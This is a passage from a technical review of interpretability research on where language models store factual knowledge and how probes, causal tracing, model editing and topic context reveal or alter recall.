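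A probe can find where information is in the prompt even when the model fails to use it. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 pairs of random keys and values and asked for the value that belonged to one key. They trained linear classifiers on each layer's representation at the last position to predict where the correct pair was in the list. Accuracy rose through the early layers and was perfect at layer 13. Some layer always had near-perfect accuracy, even for questions the model answered incorrectly. The classifiers recovered the value's location, not the value itself, so a layer can contain a good index to the content even when the model doesn't produce it.

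### Readable information and used information

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, an experimenter has to change the activation and observe the effect. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, did this for an attribute that a model has to infer over a conversation. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 dialogues about planning research. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor but never stated their credentials. Okamoto and Sarti then trained probes at every fourth layer of the model's 80 to predict the partner's level from the activations just before the model's next turn.

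Accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8, where chance was 0.25, and fell to near chance by layer 40. For the intervention, they took two dialogues in which the partner had different levels, such as professor and student. They added the difference between the two activations to the student dialogue at layer L, let the model finish its computation, and applied a probe at the last layer. They calculated the effect as

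E(L) = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

Each p is the probability that the probe gives to "professor" in the altered student dialogue (patched), the original student dialogue (target) or the professor dialogue (source). A value of 1 means that the full difference reached the last layer.

Intervening at layer 8, where the probe did best, had an effect of 0.01 on the later representation of expertise. The effect was 0.86 at layer 36 (relative depth 0.45) and above 0.90 from layer 40. A random vector of the same length produced no comparable rise. The layer where expertise is easiest to read is therefore a poor place to change its later representation.

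E(L) measures the output of a probe, so it is not yet evidence about the model's answers. Patches at late layers replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but the overall difference between the next-token distributions was only about 10⁻⁸. These results would be consistent if the model assigned almost all the probability to one token and the patch only reordered very unlikely alternatives. The small effect at layer 8 also has more than one possible explanation. If the patch changed only the last position, attention in later layers could have brought back information from the student's messages in earlier turns. The study covers one model and a small set of dialogues that the model generated itself.

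Gurnee and colleagues found that the same representation can matter for one task and not for another. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the prompt didn't name, such as Spanish. The Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" about as often when the model had to continue the passage as when it had to name the language. They then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model identified the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

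A readout can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at roughly the right place, yet the lens showed no numbers, and altering the directions for numbers had no effect. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered correctly, the lens did show numbers, and the same alteration changed the answer. This matters for facts because Gurnee and colleagues include simple one-step recall among the tasks a model can do without the representations their lens detects.

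The model does use some readable words to find other facts. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The representation of "spider" might already have contained some of the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried replacing answers directly. Replacing the intermediate word took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

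### Control tasks and topic leakage

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, test how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own learning. As Ju and colleagues describe the method, the experimenter gives the inputs random labels and trains a second probe on them. The difference between the two probes' scores is called selectivity. In the periodic-table study, the experimenter could assign each element a random number and use it in all 11 wordings. If a probe recovered the random numbers almost as well as the atomic numbers, most of its success would come from memorising elements.

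Another problem is topic leakage, in which a probe appears to recover a fact but only detects the topic. Suppose an experimenter probes a layer for the correct completion of a sentence, which is either "planet" or "metal". Half of the prompts are about astronomy and half about chemistry, and "planet" is correct for 90% of the astronomy prompts and 10% of the chemistry prompts. A probe that detects only the topic will be right 90% of the time.

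A control task wouldn't reveal this. Random labels have no connection to topic, so the probe would do badly on them and its selectivity would be high. The experimenter has to compare the probe with a classifier that already knows the topic T:

I(R → Y | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | R, T)

In this example, H(Y) is 1 bit and H(Y | T) is 0.47 bits, so the topic alone gives 0.53 bits of information about the answer. A layer with 0.53 bits of usable information about the answer may therefore encode only the topic. This is a realistic concern because Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's idiom probes did worse on sentences from other topics.

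Other regularities in the data can leak information in the same way. In the dialogues of Okamoto and Sarti, for example, half of the professors' partners were also professors, and no student was paired with another student. A classifier given only the speaker's own level, which the model's instructions describe, could identify the partner's level in 6 of every 14 cases, or 43%. This is well below the 79% their probe reached, but it is a better baseline than 25%.

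### Separating storage from indexing

To separate storage from indexing, an experiment has to keep the topic constant, compare known facts with invented ones, test on entities the probe has not seen, and intervene at every layer. None of the studies above did all four.

Questions about which planet a moon orbits would be suitable. All the prompts are about astronomy, so the topic alone doesn't indicate whether the answer is Saturn or Neptune. Half of the moons are real, such as Titan (Saturn) and Triton (Neptune), and the model names their planets correctly when the question is worded in several ways. The other moons have invented names, such as "Velar", and the experimenter assigns each a planet at random. Both halves use the same few planets as answers, so all the answer words are familiar. Some prompts state the invented moon's planet, while others replace that sentence with an irrelevant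 one of the same length.

The experimenter trains probes to predict which planet a moon orbits, then tests them on other moons. For invented moons whose planet the prompt doesn't state, accuracy should be at chance in every layer. Higher accuracy would mean the probes are using another clue, perhaps the spelling of the names. If the probes succeed on real moons they weren't trained on, the layers where they succeed may encode which planet a moon orbits, though the probes could also succeed because the model represents moons of the same planet in similar ways.

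Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, can help decide between these explanations. The experimenter takes the activation from a prompt asking which planet Triton orbits and inserts it at the same layer in a prompt asking the same about Titan. An answer of "Neptune" is ambiguous, because the activation might contain the planet or only identify Triton. The experimenter therefore repeats the patch while holding the outputs of all later MLPs at the values they had for Titan. If the answer is still "Neptune", the later MLPs didn't have to retrieve it for Triton. If the answer returns to "Saturn", they probably did. Attention weights may hold facts too, so they need a similar test. Doing this at each layer would show where the activation begins to contain the planet as well as identify the moon.

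A test with invented moons copies an activation from a prompt that states "Velar orbits Neptune" into the same prompt without that sentence. Neither the weights nor the second prompt connects Velar with Neptune, so if the model now reliably gives the assigned planet, the activation must have carried that content. If the patch works only when the second prompt also contains the statement, the activation more likely indicated where to find that content.

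For the last comparison, the experimenter averages activations over many astronomy pages that state the invented facts, subtracts the average for chemistry pages, and adds the resulting topic vector to prompts that don't state those facts. The outcome is the correct planet's score minus the average score of the other planets, which cancels any general rise in the scores of astronomy words. If topic only selects among pretrained facts, the vector may increase this margin for real moons but should not for invented ones.

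## Where known facts are held and how they are recalled

If topics select among stored facts, the place where a model recalls those facts limits where a topic can affect the choice. Much research on recall uses short prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which GPT models complete with "Seattle".

Between 2022 and 2023, this research produced an account that is still influential. In the early layers, attention brings "Space" to the position of "Needle", so the last token of the name comes to represent the whole subject. MLPs at this position then add facts about the subject, including its city, to the residual stream. In later layers, attention copies "Seattle" to the final position, where the model predicts the next token. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the model forms a combined feature for a subject, and this feature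 then retrieves facts such as "plays basketball" from the weights.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the activations behind such answers in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run they save every activation. In the second they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third they add the same noise but restore one saved activation, at one position and one layer. Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" summarise the result:

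total effect = P(noise-free) − P(noise)

indirect effect = P(noise, one activation restored) − P(noise)

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, almost half. At this position, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring the last layers at the final position also had a large effect, as expected, because the output layer acts directly on that position.

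Meng and colleagues tested whether a restored activation contains "Seattle" or only identifies the Space Needle, using the same control as in the proposed experiment with Titan and Triton. They repeated the third run with the MLP outputs at the subject position fixed to their values from the noisy run. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring them in higher layers worked almost as well as before. The early activations therefore seem to work as an index, and the MLPs above them seem to supply the content. Fixing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

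Layer 15 has a relative depth of 0.31, so the peak falls just short of the middle third of the network. A more important limit for the question of topic is that the noise affects only the subject. The rest of the prompt, including any earlier page about Seattle or architecture, is intact in all three runs. Causal tracing can therefore show where information about the subject has an effect, but not where a topic from the context does.

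### Writing a fact into one layer

From these results, Meng and colleagues concluded that each MLP in the middle layers takes in a representation of the subject and returns properties the model has memorised about it. They conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any of these layers. To test this, they tried to write a false fact, that the Space Needle is in Paris, into a single MLP. They called the method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

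ROME treats the MLP's second matrix W as the kind of key-value memory described earlier. It first needs a key for the subject. The activation at "Needle" changes with the text before it, so they put 50 short random texts in front of the name and averaged the results. They then searched for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at "Needle". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the building remains a building. The last step changes the matrix:

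Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / ((C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ k\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C records which directions the keys of ordinary text use most, and its inverse reduces the change along them. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a different subject whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with k\* receives a tenth of the change, and one whose key is orthogonal to k\* receives none.

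On 10,000 test questions, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so the success rate alone is weak evidence for the theory. ROME mainly shows that one matrix at one position can carry a specific association. But v\* comes from a search for any vector that makes the model output "Paris". The edit would therefore work if the layer held the original fact, but it might also work if the layer were only a convenient place to override it.

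Meng and colleagues averaged a subject's key over random texts because the key depends on context. A preceding page of astronomy could therefore prime recall by changing the key for "Mercury" and so changing what the MLPs return. They deliberately removed most of this variation, so ROME's success doesn't show how much a topic alters recall.

### How the answer reaches the final position

Causal tracing does not show how "Seattle" gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines this. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) summarises the earlier paper's methods and findings. One of those methods, attention knockout, stops the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions in a band of layers. If the probability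 of the answer falls sharply, the prediction depended on information from those positions in those layers.

Geva and colleagues found that blocking the final position's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by 60%, while blocking its access to the other words in early layers lowered it by 45%. They concluded that the final position first receives the relation, such as "is in the city of", while MLPs add attributes to the subject's position, and that attention in the middle and upper layers then extracts the requested attribute. They also used the logit lens to look for the answer in the outputs of attention and the MLPs.

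On this account, the MLP weights store the facts, but some selection happens later, when attention picks "Seattle" out of everything the model has gathered about the Space Needle. A topic from earlier text could influence recall at the subject, by changing what the MLPs add, or at the final position, by changing what attention extracts. These are different mechanisms, but the location claim would allow both.

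### Tracing a fact and editing it

If causal tracing finds the layer where a model stores a fact, editing that layer should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that the traced layer is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. This casts doubt on using tracing to infer where facts are stored, because Meng and colleagues had used successful edits to support that inference.

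Saynova and colleagues reply that tracing and editing may measure different things, a possibility that Hase and colleagues raise themselves. Tracing shows which activations matter when the model recalls the original fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can make it produce another answer. These locations could plausibly differ because a vector that an edited early layer adds at "Needle" stays in the residual stream and can outweigh what later layers contribute, even if the original fact was in those later layers.

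A second reply is the conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. If so, edits should work in many layers, and the exact location of the peak should matter little. This would explain edits that work within the middle range, but not those that work well outside it.

Both replies defend causal tracing but weaken the evidence from editing. If an edit can succeed in a layer that didn't store the original fact, then ROME's success can't confirm that the traced layer stored it. The evidence for storage in the middle MLPs then comes mainly from tracing and knockout experiments. This evidence is fairly good for facts the model knows, but a model can sometimes answer correctly without knowing the fact.

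### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or because her name looks Swedish. Saynova and colleagues checked the 1,209 statements in Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They found that 510 probably allowed this kind of shortcut, and that 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

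They therefore built four new sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. The exact recall set had correct answers about well-known subjects. The model gave each answer under at least five wordings, and their filters found no shortcut that would explain it. The guesswork set had answers of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that weren't stable across wordings. The generic text set had sentences from Wikipedia whose next word isn't a fact. The fourth set had confident answers about people with invented names. The model can't have learned anything about these people, so its answers must come from heuristics, such as guessing a country from a name.

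The table shows results for GPT-2 XL. The last two columns show how much the answer's probability falls when the final position can't attend to the subject, or can't attend to the other words in the early layers.

| Kind of prediction | Where causal tracing finds the clearest effect | Without access to the subject | Without early access to the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token | 80% | 15–45% |
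| Guesswork | Late layers at the final position | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | Late layers at the final position | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall clearly depends on the middle MLPs at the subject. Saynova and colleagues suggest that for guesses and generic text, late MLPs at the final position raise the probability of a suitable word. For generic text, the subject has little effect on this. Answers based on heuristics had no clear peak in causal tracing, and blocking access to the subject didn't lower their probability. Some of these heuristics depend on the subject's name and others on the wording of the prompt, so the average result for heuristics probably combines several processes.

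The sets also show that averaging over prompts can mislead. Saynova and colleagues mixed prompts that the model answered by exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in nearly equal parts, and the average tracing result again peaked in the middle MLPs at the subject. The model used exact recall for only about a third of these prompts, but a reader who saw only the average might conclude that it did so for all of them.

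The comparison has some weaknesses. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL contains 1,322 prompts but only 191 different facts. Saynova and colleagues judged whether the model had memorised a fact partly by how often a Wikipedia page was visited, and they acknowledge that their filters miss some shortcuts. The results also differed between answers with high and low probabilities, so exact recall may differ from guesswork partly because the model assigns recalled answers a higher probability. Still, causal tracing led to the same conclusions in both Llama 2 models. A small classifier given the tracing results could also distinguish the four kinds of prediction with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.78, where chance is 0.25.

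An effect of topic priming in the late layers would mean different things depending on whether the model is recalling a fact or guessing. Suppose a page about Swedish literature raises the probability of "Sweden" after "Astrid Lindgren was born in". If the model has stored Lindgren's birthplace, the page may have helped it recall that fact. If it hasn't, the page can still make "Sweden" a better guess, and co-occurrence knowledge in the late MLPs would be enough for that. The higher probability alone therefore doesn't show that the topic selected a stored fact about Lindgren.

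A topic effect in late layers at the final position is therefore weak evidence of selection among facts, because guesses and generic text depend most on those layers. An experimenter should first sort the questions by whether the model recalls the answer, as Saynova and colleagues did. An invented person with a Swedish-sounding name would be a useful control. If the page makes "Sweden" more likely by the same amount for this person as for Lindgren, the increase doesn't require any fact about Lindgren's birth.

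### Facts in the embeddings, selection in the MLP

Meng and colleagues argue that the MLPs store facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a transformer can instead store facts in the embeddings and use an MLP only to select among them. Their one-layer model learns facts about N subjects and R relations, with one randomly assigned answer for each subject and relation. Given a subject and a relation, such as "Space Needle" and "city", the model has to predict the answer.

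They prove that each subject's embedding can contain all R of its answers, one next to the other. The MLP then needs to pass on only the part that belongs to the relation in the question. A simplified example with invented codes shows how this can work. Suppose the code for "Seattle" is 1, 0, 1 and the code for "tower" is 0, 1, 1. The embedding of the Space Needle then contains

(1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1)

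with its city first and its type second. For each number b, the MLP computes

max(0, b + g − 1)

where g is 1 if the question asks for that part and 0 if it doesn't. When g is 1, the result is b. When g is 0, the result is always 0. A question about the city therefore gives (1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0), the code for "Seattle". Nothing in this calculation is specific to the Space Needle. If we replace the first three numbers with a code for "Paris", the same MLP returns "Paris".

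In the general construction, the required length of the embeddings and width of the MLP grow only with R log N, so doubling the number of subjects adds a fixed amount to both. But the embedding table has one row for each subject, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a model that stores its facts in the MLP. The facts are still in the trained weights, but they are in the embedding table, which the model already uses for lookup.

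To test whether ordinary training produces this solution, they trained models on 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations. With embeddings of 128 dimensions or more, the models memorised every fact. When they fixed the embeddings at random values and trained only the rest of the network, the models needed at least 512 dimensions to learn 16 relations. A linear map for each relation recovered the answers almost perfectly from the learned embeddings, but only at chance level from the fixed ones. When they altered the part of a subject's representation that belonged to one relation, the model usually changed its answer for that relation and kept its answers for the others.

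In the most direct test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained model and assigned every subject a new set of random answers. They calculated new embeddings that contained these answers in the format the linear maps had revealed, and left the MLP unchanged. The model reached what they call substantial accuracy on the new facts without retraining. An MLP that had memorised the original subject-answer pairs couldn't have done this, so the model's MLP must have learned a general procedure for selecting an answer from the embedding.

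The errors of smaller models fit the same explanation. With 16 relations and embeddings that were too short, 78% to 84% of errors gave the subject's answer for a different relation, such as "tower" when the correct answer was the city. Random errors would do this only 0.37% of the time. At a similar accuracy of about 0.57, such mistakes made up 84% of errors with learned embeddings and 39% with fixed ones. When the embedding is too short, the answers overlap and the MLP can't separate them cleanly.

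This is the clearest demonstration that an MLP can select facts without storing them. It suggests that topic may play a similar role. The vector for "Mercury" might contain both "planet" and "metal", and a page about astronomy might open the gate for "planet", much as the word "city" opens it for the Space Needle's city. Ravfogel and colleagues tested relations, not topics, so this idea extends their model.

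The frozen-MLP test also supports separating the claim that the MLP selects content from the claim that it adds no new content. The new pairs of subjects and answers were not in the training data, but the MLP returned many of the answers correctly because the new embeddings contained them.

### From one layer to many

In the one-layer model, each subject is a single token with its own embedding. Real models split many names into several tokens, so "Space Needle" as a whole has no embedding that could hold its city. The network first has to combine those tokens into a vector for the subject. If MLPs in the early and middle layers add the city during this process, they store the fact, and later layers only have to select it. Both accounts could then be right about different parts of the same network.

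Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, using names of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Each probe used the activation at the last token of a name to predict the output layer's direction for the first token of the answer. They scored the probes on names not used in training, by the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so a first-place answer counts 1 and a second-place answer counts 0.5. In the best layer, the score was 0.69 for people, 0.56 for buildings and 0.44 for films.

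This best layer was usually between 50% and 80% of the way through the network. For people, the embeddings alone gave a score of 0.44. A surname's last token can suggest a nationality or native language, so part of this score may reflect the same shortcuts that Saynova and colleagues found. The rise after the embeddings is better evidence that the network gathers information about the subject through its layers. On a separate set of Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the probes ranked the correct token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Their accuracy on this set peaked about 75% of the way through the network.

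These peaks are much deeper than layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues found the strongest effect at the subject. The models and methods differ, so the gap may have several causes. An attribute might also remain easy to read from the subject's residual stream long after attention has copied it elsewhere. Ravfogel and colleagues intervened only on their small models, so their probe results from pretrained models are correlational and can't settle this.

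The theory from Ravfogel and colleagues also sets a limit on pure selection. To answer a chained question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" without intermediate steps, a model needs either an MLP wide enough to work as a lookup table or embeddings with room for the answers to every possible chain. With 16 relations and three steps, each subject has 4,096 chains. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If the model writes out each step, however, the intermediate answer becomes a new token with its own embedding, and simple selection is enough again. Real facts are also less random than those in the experiments. Cities, countries and languages are correlated, and a network could exploit these regularities instead of storing each answer separately.

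### Facts spread over many neurons

The experiments so far treat an MLP as one component, but it consists of thousands of neurons, the units between its two matrices. Each neuron has a vector that is fixed after training, and it adds this vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the text. A neuron's vector can therefore contain part of an answer, and its activation determines when the model uses that part.

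Researchers have often avoided studying single neurons because many respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in layer 28 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in questions about two unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

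The vector of such a neuron supplies "John", but other parts of the network have to activate the neuron for the right subject, so it doesn't contain either fact on its own. In key-value memory terms, two keys share one value. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they tested facts by switching neurons off, they usually had to switch off many before the model got a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. They conclude that facts are distributed over many neurons and still readable.

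Other recent work partly supports this view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had either a single role in the model's computations or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some combined several meanings. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that an earlier Goodfire essay by Nick Cammarata, one of the same researchers, defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. The definition matters for the "John" neuron, which has one meaning if we look at its output and at least two if we look at the topics that activate it.

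### Storing a fact or marking its topic

A neuron related to the Space Needle might represent Seattle, the state of Washington or towers in general. Only a neuron for Seattle specifies the answer, but switching off any of the three could make the model answer wrongly. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the scores of "Seattle" and "Tacoma", another city in Washington, and a second neuron adds 2 to the score of "Seattle" alone. The first row shows the total scores, including what the rest of the network contributes.

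| Neuron switched off | Score of "Seattle" | Score of "Tacoma" | Score of "Paris" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | Seattle |
| The Washington neuron | 1 | 0 | 2 | Paris |
| The Seattle neuron | 2 | 3 | 2 | Tacoma |

Without the Washington neuron, the model answers "Paris", even though that neuron doesn't help it choose between Seattle and Tacoma. If we only count wrong answers, both the Washington neuron and the Seattle neuron seem to store the fact. We can tell them apart by the margin of "Seattle" over "Tacoma", which is 1 without the Washington neuron and −1 without the Seattle neuron. Experimenters should therefore compare the correct answer with wrong ones from the same topic. Otherwise, finding that related neurons support a fact doesn't show whether they store it or only index it.

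There is evidence for neurons that mark context in both the first layer and the middle layers of transformers. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that depend on properties of the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. Attention in that layer forms a rough summary of the text, and the neurons respond to it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which covers seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, reports that middle layers seem to have neurons dedicated to broader features of the context.

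Other neurons help find a specific answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small sets of neurons that carry out steps such as mapping a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. These neurons do more than mark a topic, because recognising the subject as American geography isn't enough to tell which state a city is in. But the same neurons may handle many cities, so they don't necessarily store each fact separately.

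A model can also fail to recall a fact that is still in its weights, which makes the fact seem to be gone. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

If recall adds up the contributions of many related neurons, topics and facts are less distinct than the comparison with a book's index suggests. A page about Washington could activate the Washington neuron before the model reaches a question about the Space Needle. Attention could then carry that neuron's contribution to the final position, where it would raise the logits of both "Seattle" and "Tacoma". The topic would supply part of the answer directly, as well as help the model find the rest. This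 contribution would still come from a vector fixed during training, so it wouldn't add any fact that pretraining hadn't supplied.

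## How context on a topic changes which known facts are recalled

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it when asked. If the model then answers correctly when given a passage on the same subject that doesn't contain the answer, it either recalled the fact or guessed. Ruling out guesses would show that context affects which stored facts the model recalls. This test needs only the model's answers, so researchers can run it on commercial models with private weights.

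### Facts that models hold but fail to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 13 models from OpenAI and Google. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which is very likely part of the models' pretraining data. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

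For each fact, the model received the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and had to continue it. The text on the band Love and Money, for example, names the other three founders and breaks off at "along with bassist". In a second version, a question about the bassist replaced the unfinished sentence, because chat models can continue a text without mentioning the fact.

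Four more questions came without the article. Two direct questions asked for the bassist in different words, and two reverse questions named the bassist and asked for the band. Each model answered every prompt eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade g of a prompt is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out answers that are only partly right or that the grader can't judge. Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

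- A fact is encoded if g > 0.5 for at least one of the two prompts with the article text.
- A fact is known if g > 0.5 for all four questions without the article text.

Knowledge was tested both with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model can write before its answer, but encoding was tested only without it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all facts without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. Smaller models more often lacked facts altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

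Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if GPT-5 gets one of two prompts right, but as known only if it gets all four questions right. The encoding prompts also test only whether GPT-5 can name the bassist, not the band. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the encoded facts, and both reverse questions for 74%. Counting only the direct questions gives a fairer estimate of how much the context helped. By that measure, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it could produce with the article text.

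Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between question phrasings in 104 comparisons. The popularity of the article mattered much more. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of these encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Rare facts therefore seem to depend more on a helpful context.

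Thinking can provide some of that context. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model asked where Oasis first performed might write about the band's early years in Manchester, which then helps it recall the Boardwalk club. Thinking also made these models' answers more consistent, which would not happen if it only produced a wider variety of guesses. Consistency fell in three of the Gemma models, which were not trained to think and were only prompted to reason step by step.

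### Could the models have guessed?

The article text makes guessing easier. It would rarely help a model guess a name like Bobby Paterson, but it could more easily help with a place or a date.

Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose answers that the text narrows to one correct possibility but doesn't make easy to guess. Further checks kept only 12,031 of 33,709 candidates, and later steps removed questions that were trivial or had several answers. The models answered without thinking, so they couldn't reason their way to an answer in writing. Encoding remained nearly complete in the strongest models when the threshold for g was raised from 0.5 to 0.99, so occasional lucky guesses can't explain the result. However, a model that makes the same good guess every time would still pass.

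These precautions have gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which answers were guessable, and it was also one of the 13 models tested. The manual review concentrated on questions that several strong models got wrong, but easily guessed facts would be among the questions they got right. The smallest Gemma model's failures show that not every reader can guess most of the answers from the text, but small models are also worse at guessing. Even the results for thinking are ambiguous, because a guessable fact would count as encoded and thinking would also make it easier to work out.

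A rough calculation suggests that guessing still can't account for most of the gap. Suppose a model encodes 96 of every 100 facts and recalls 70 of them without thinking. It produces the other 26 only when given the article text. If all 26 were guesses, the model would have correctly guessed 26 of the 30 facts it didn't know, or 87%, which is implausibly high for answers chosen to be hard to guess. If the model could guess half of the facts missing from its weights, 8 facts would be missing and only 4 of the 26 would be guesses.

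Repeating the procedure with articles about events after a model's training cutoff could measure the guess rate. The model can't have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how often it can guess them from the text alone.

Even with guesses ruled out, the experiment wouldn't show that topic restores recall. The prompt reproduces the text the model probably learned the fact from, so the exact sequence of words may be a better cue than the topic. To separate the two, an experimenter could replace the article with a different text about Scottish bands of the 1980s. If the model then named Paterson more often than after an unrelated text, topic alone would have helped. The improvement in recall from thinking is some evidence that it does, because a model that thinks usually writes related details rather than the original article.

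### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller cue than a whole passage. They gave quiz questions to 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, started each response with the first token of the correct answer, and let the model continue. They based their main results on answers of at least two tokens, so the model always had to supply the rest of the answer.

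On the English questions, supplying the correct first token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong one also lowered it in further tests on Llama 3.1. Lengthening the correct prefix corrected fewer additional errors than the first token had, except in the three weakest models, which needed longer prefixes for long answers.

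As with the article text, the cue might help a model guess. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may say "Paris" without knowing the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore devised a crossed-cue control. They selected questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices, then paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a place. Each question received its own correct first token in one run and its partner's in another. They chose the pairs so that the model gave the two tokens similar probabilities before seeing either cue.

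Either token usually made the model change its original answer, so a changed answer is weak evidence of what the model knows. The model's confidence as it continues is more informative. Confidence is higher when the model's probability is concentrated on fewer possible next tokens. The table shows how often confidence was higher after the correct token, and how often the final answer exactly matched an accepted one.

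| Model | More confident after the correct token | Correct without a cue | Correct when confidence chooses between the two tokens | Correct with the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

If the cue only narrowed down the possible answers, the model should be more confident in the correct token about half the time. The actual figures are only somewhat higher. Suppose a model always favours the correct token when it has stored the answer and is otherwise equally likely to favour either token. A figure of 60% would then mean that it had stored 20% of these answers, and 66.7% would mean about a third. These figures cover only errors in which the correct start was not among the model's candidates, so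 the share of stored answers among all errors could be higher.

The control also doesn't rule out an effect of co-occurrence knowledge. Sok and colleagues matched the pairs by answer type and probability, but not by subject. "Saturn" fits the subject of a question about planets, whereas another question's answer may not. The model could therefore continue the start of "Saturn" more confidently even if it hadn't stored the fact. Pairing two questions about astronomy would remove much of this advantage.

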